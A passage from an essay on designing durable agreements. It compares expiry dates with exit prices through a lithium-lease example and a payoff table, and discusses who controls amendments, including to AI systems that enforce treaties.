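The neighbour would prefer a lease without any of these terms, but it might not place much value on the lease's last years. At a discount rate of 8 percent, sixty years of 10 units a year are worth about 124 units at signing, and the second thirty years account for only 11. The small country could therefore offer to take 11 units less in cash for a lease that ended in year thirty. People living in year forty would see that as a great bargain. But a government about to default needs every unit now, and a neighbour that expected the price of lithium to rise would ask for much more.

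The neighbour may also reasonably suspect that a government which asks for an exit clause plans to use it. A rule that applies to everyone avoids this suspicion. Jefferson wanted France to declare in its constitution that nobody could validly commit the nation to a debt for more than 19 years, so that lenders would know the limit in advance. A delegate whose principal had no legal power to sign a longer lease would not need to explain why it wanted a shorter one. The neighbour could still pay less or buy its lithium elsewhere. Jefferson welcomed that effect on loans because he thought governments that could borrow less would fight fewer wars.

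### The cost of a renewal date

The weaker party may regret an expiry date even when the stronger one accepts it. Forethought warns that whoever is more powerful at renewal will dictate the new terms, which could forfeit much of the benefit of a longer deal. If the United States and China agreed to share power for 20 years and one of them became far more powerful in that time, the other would lose the agreement's protection when it most needed it.

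Both sides would also have a reason to compete to become stronger before the renewal date. Suppose that at renewal they will divide 40 units in proportion to what each has spent on becoming stronger. Each side then does best by spending 10 units. They divide the 40 units evenly, as they would have if neither had spent anything, so the 20 units they spent are wasted. Forethought adds that the original deal might unravel before it expired. The parties could reduce this danger by keeping some terms, such as limits on weapons, in force after the rest had lapsed.

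### An expiry date and an exit price compared

Giving the choice to only one party avoids some of these problems. The table compares two terms for the agreement that gives A 80 units a year and B 20. Under the first, the agreement expires and the parties negotiate a new one, splitting any gain over their outside options equally. Under the second, the agreement continues, but B alone may leave for 10 units a year. Each cell shows A's income, then B's.

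| Outside options (A, B) | Neither device | Expiry date | Exit price for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50, 35 | 80, 20 | 57.5, 42.5 | 75, 25 |
| 90, 5 | 80, 20 | 92.5, 7.5 | 80, 20 |
| 50, 60 | 85, 25 | 50, 60 | 60, 50 |

B has grown stronger in the first row and weaker in the second. If these two outcomes are equally likely and the third is impossible, B gets an average of 25 units with the expiry date and 22.5 with the exit price. But a poor party has more to fear from a bad outcome. If B's utility is the logarithm of its income, the expiry date's even chance of 42.5 or 7.5 is worth about as much to B as a steady 18, which is less than the 20 it would get from a completely rigid agreement. The exit price is worth about as much as a steady 22.

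A should also prefer the exit price, because A loses an average of only 2.5 units a year with it, compared with 5 with the expiry date. So the exit price is safer for B and easier to get A to accept. Its benefits depend on how high the parties set it, since a price of 15 units or more would not help B in the first row.

The expiry date is the better choice for B if B's chance of growing stronger is above about 65 percent. A government that signs a month before default can reasonably expect to be stronger twenty years later, so the small country might well have preferred an expiry date. Workers who expect machines to replace them should choose the exit price, or no flexibility at all.

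### Who controls the changes

Agreements that last for decades usually need an amendment procedure, and whoever controls it can undo the other terms. The International Whaling Commission can amend parts of the 1946 whaling convention, which whaling countries had signed partly to keep their industry going. Many countries without whaling fleets joined later, and in 1982 the commission voted 25 to 7 for a moratorium on commercial whaling. Norway used its right to object and carried on whaling, and Japan left the commission in 2019. Conservationists may welcome the moratorium, but the whaling countries that founded the agreement had lost control of it to later members.

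A powerful member can also disable the body that interprets an agreement. The United States blocked new appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which by December 2019 had too few members to hear appeals. *Treaty-Following AI* identifies the opposite risk, that an independent tribunal's rulings could depart so far from what the parties wanted that they withdraw. It also identifies a benefit, that such a tribunal can change its rulings over time, so agents do not have to apply one reading of an old text forever.

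When AI enforces an agreement, whoever maintains the software may control amendments. Forethought expects that if an AI project has a written constitution, the project's governing board would by default make the final decision on unclear cases and on changes to the constitution. The lithium lease would raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If the neighbour's engineers supply every update to the port controller, they could change how it applies the review clause without changing the lease's wording. Requiring both governments to approve each update would prevent this, but the neighbour could then block an update that the small country needed. Ethereum's operators, by contrast, could rescue The DAO's investors without the attacker's consent.

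The terms that require the least judgment are the hardest to capture in this way. An AI judge that will decide in year twenty whether the lease was well conceived gives great power to whoever trains it. Both governments can check for themselves whether an expiry date has passed or whether the small country has paid a fixed price. They would still have to make sure that the port equipment then unlocked for other buyers' ships, but they could test this every year during the lease.
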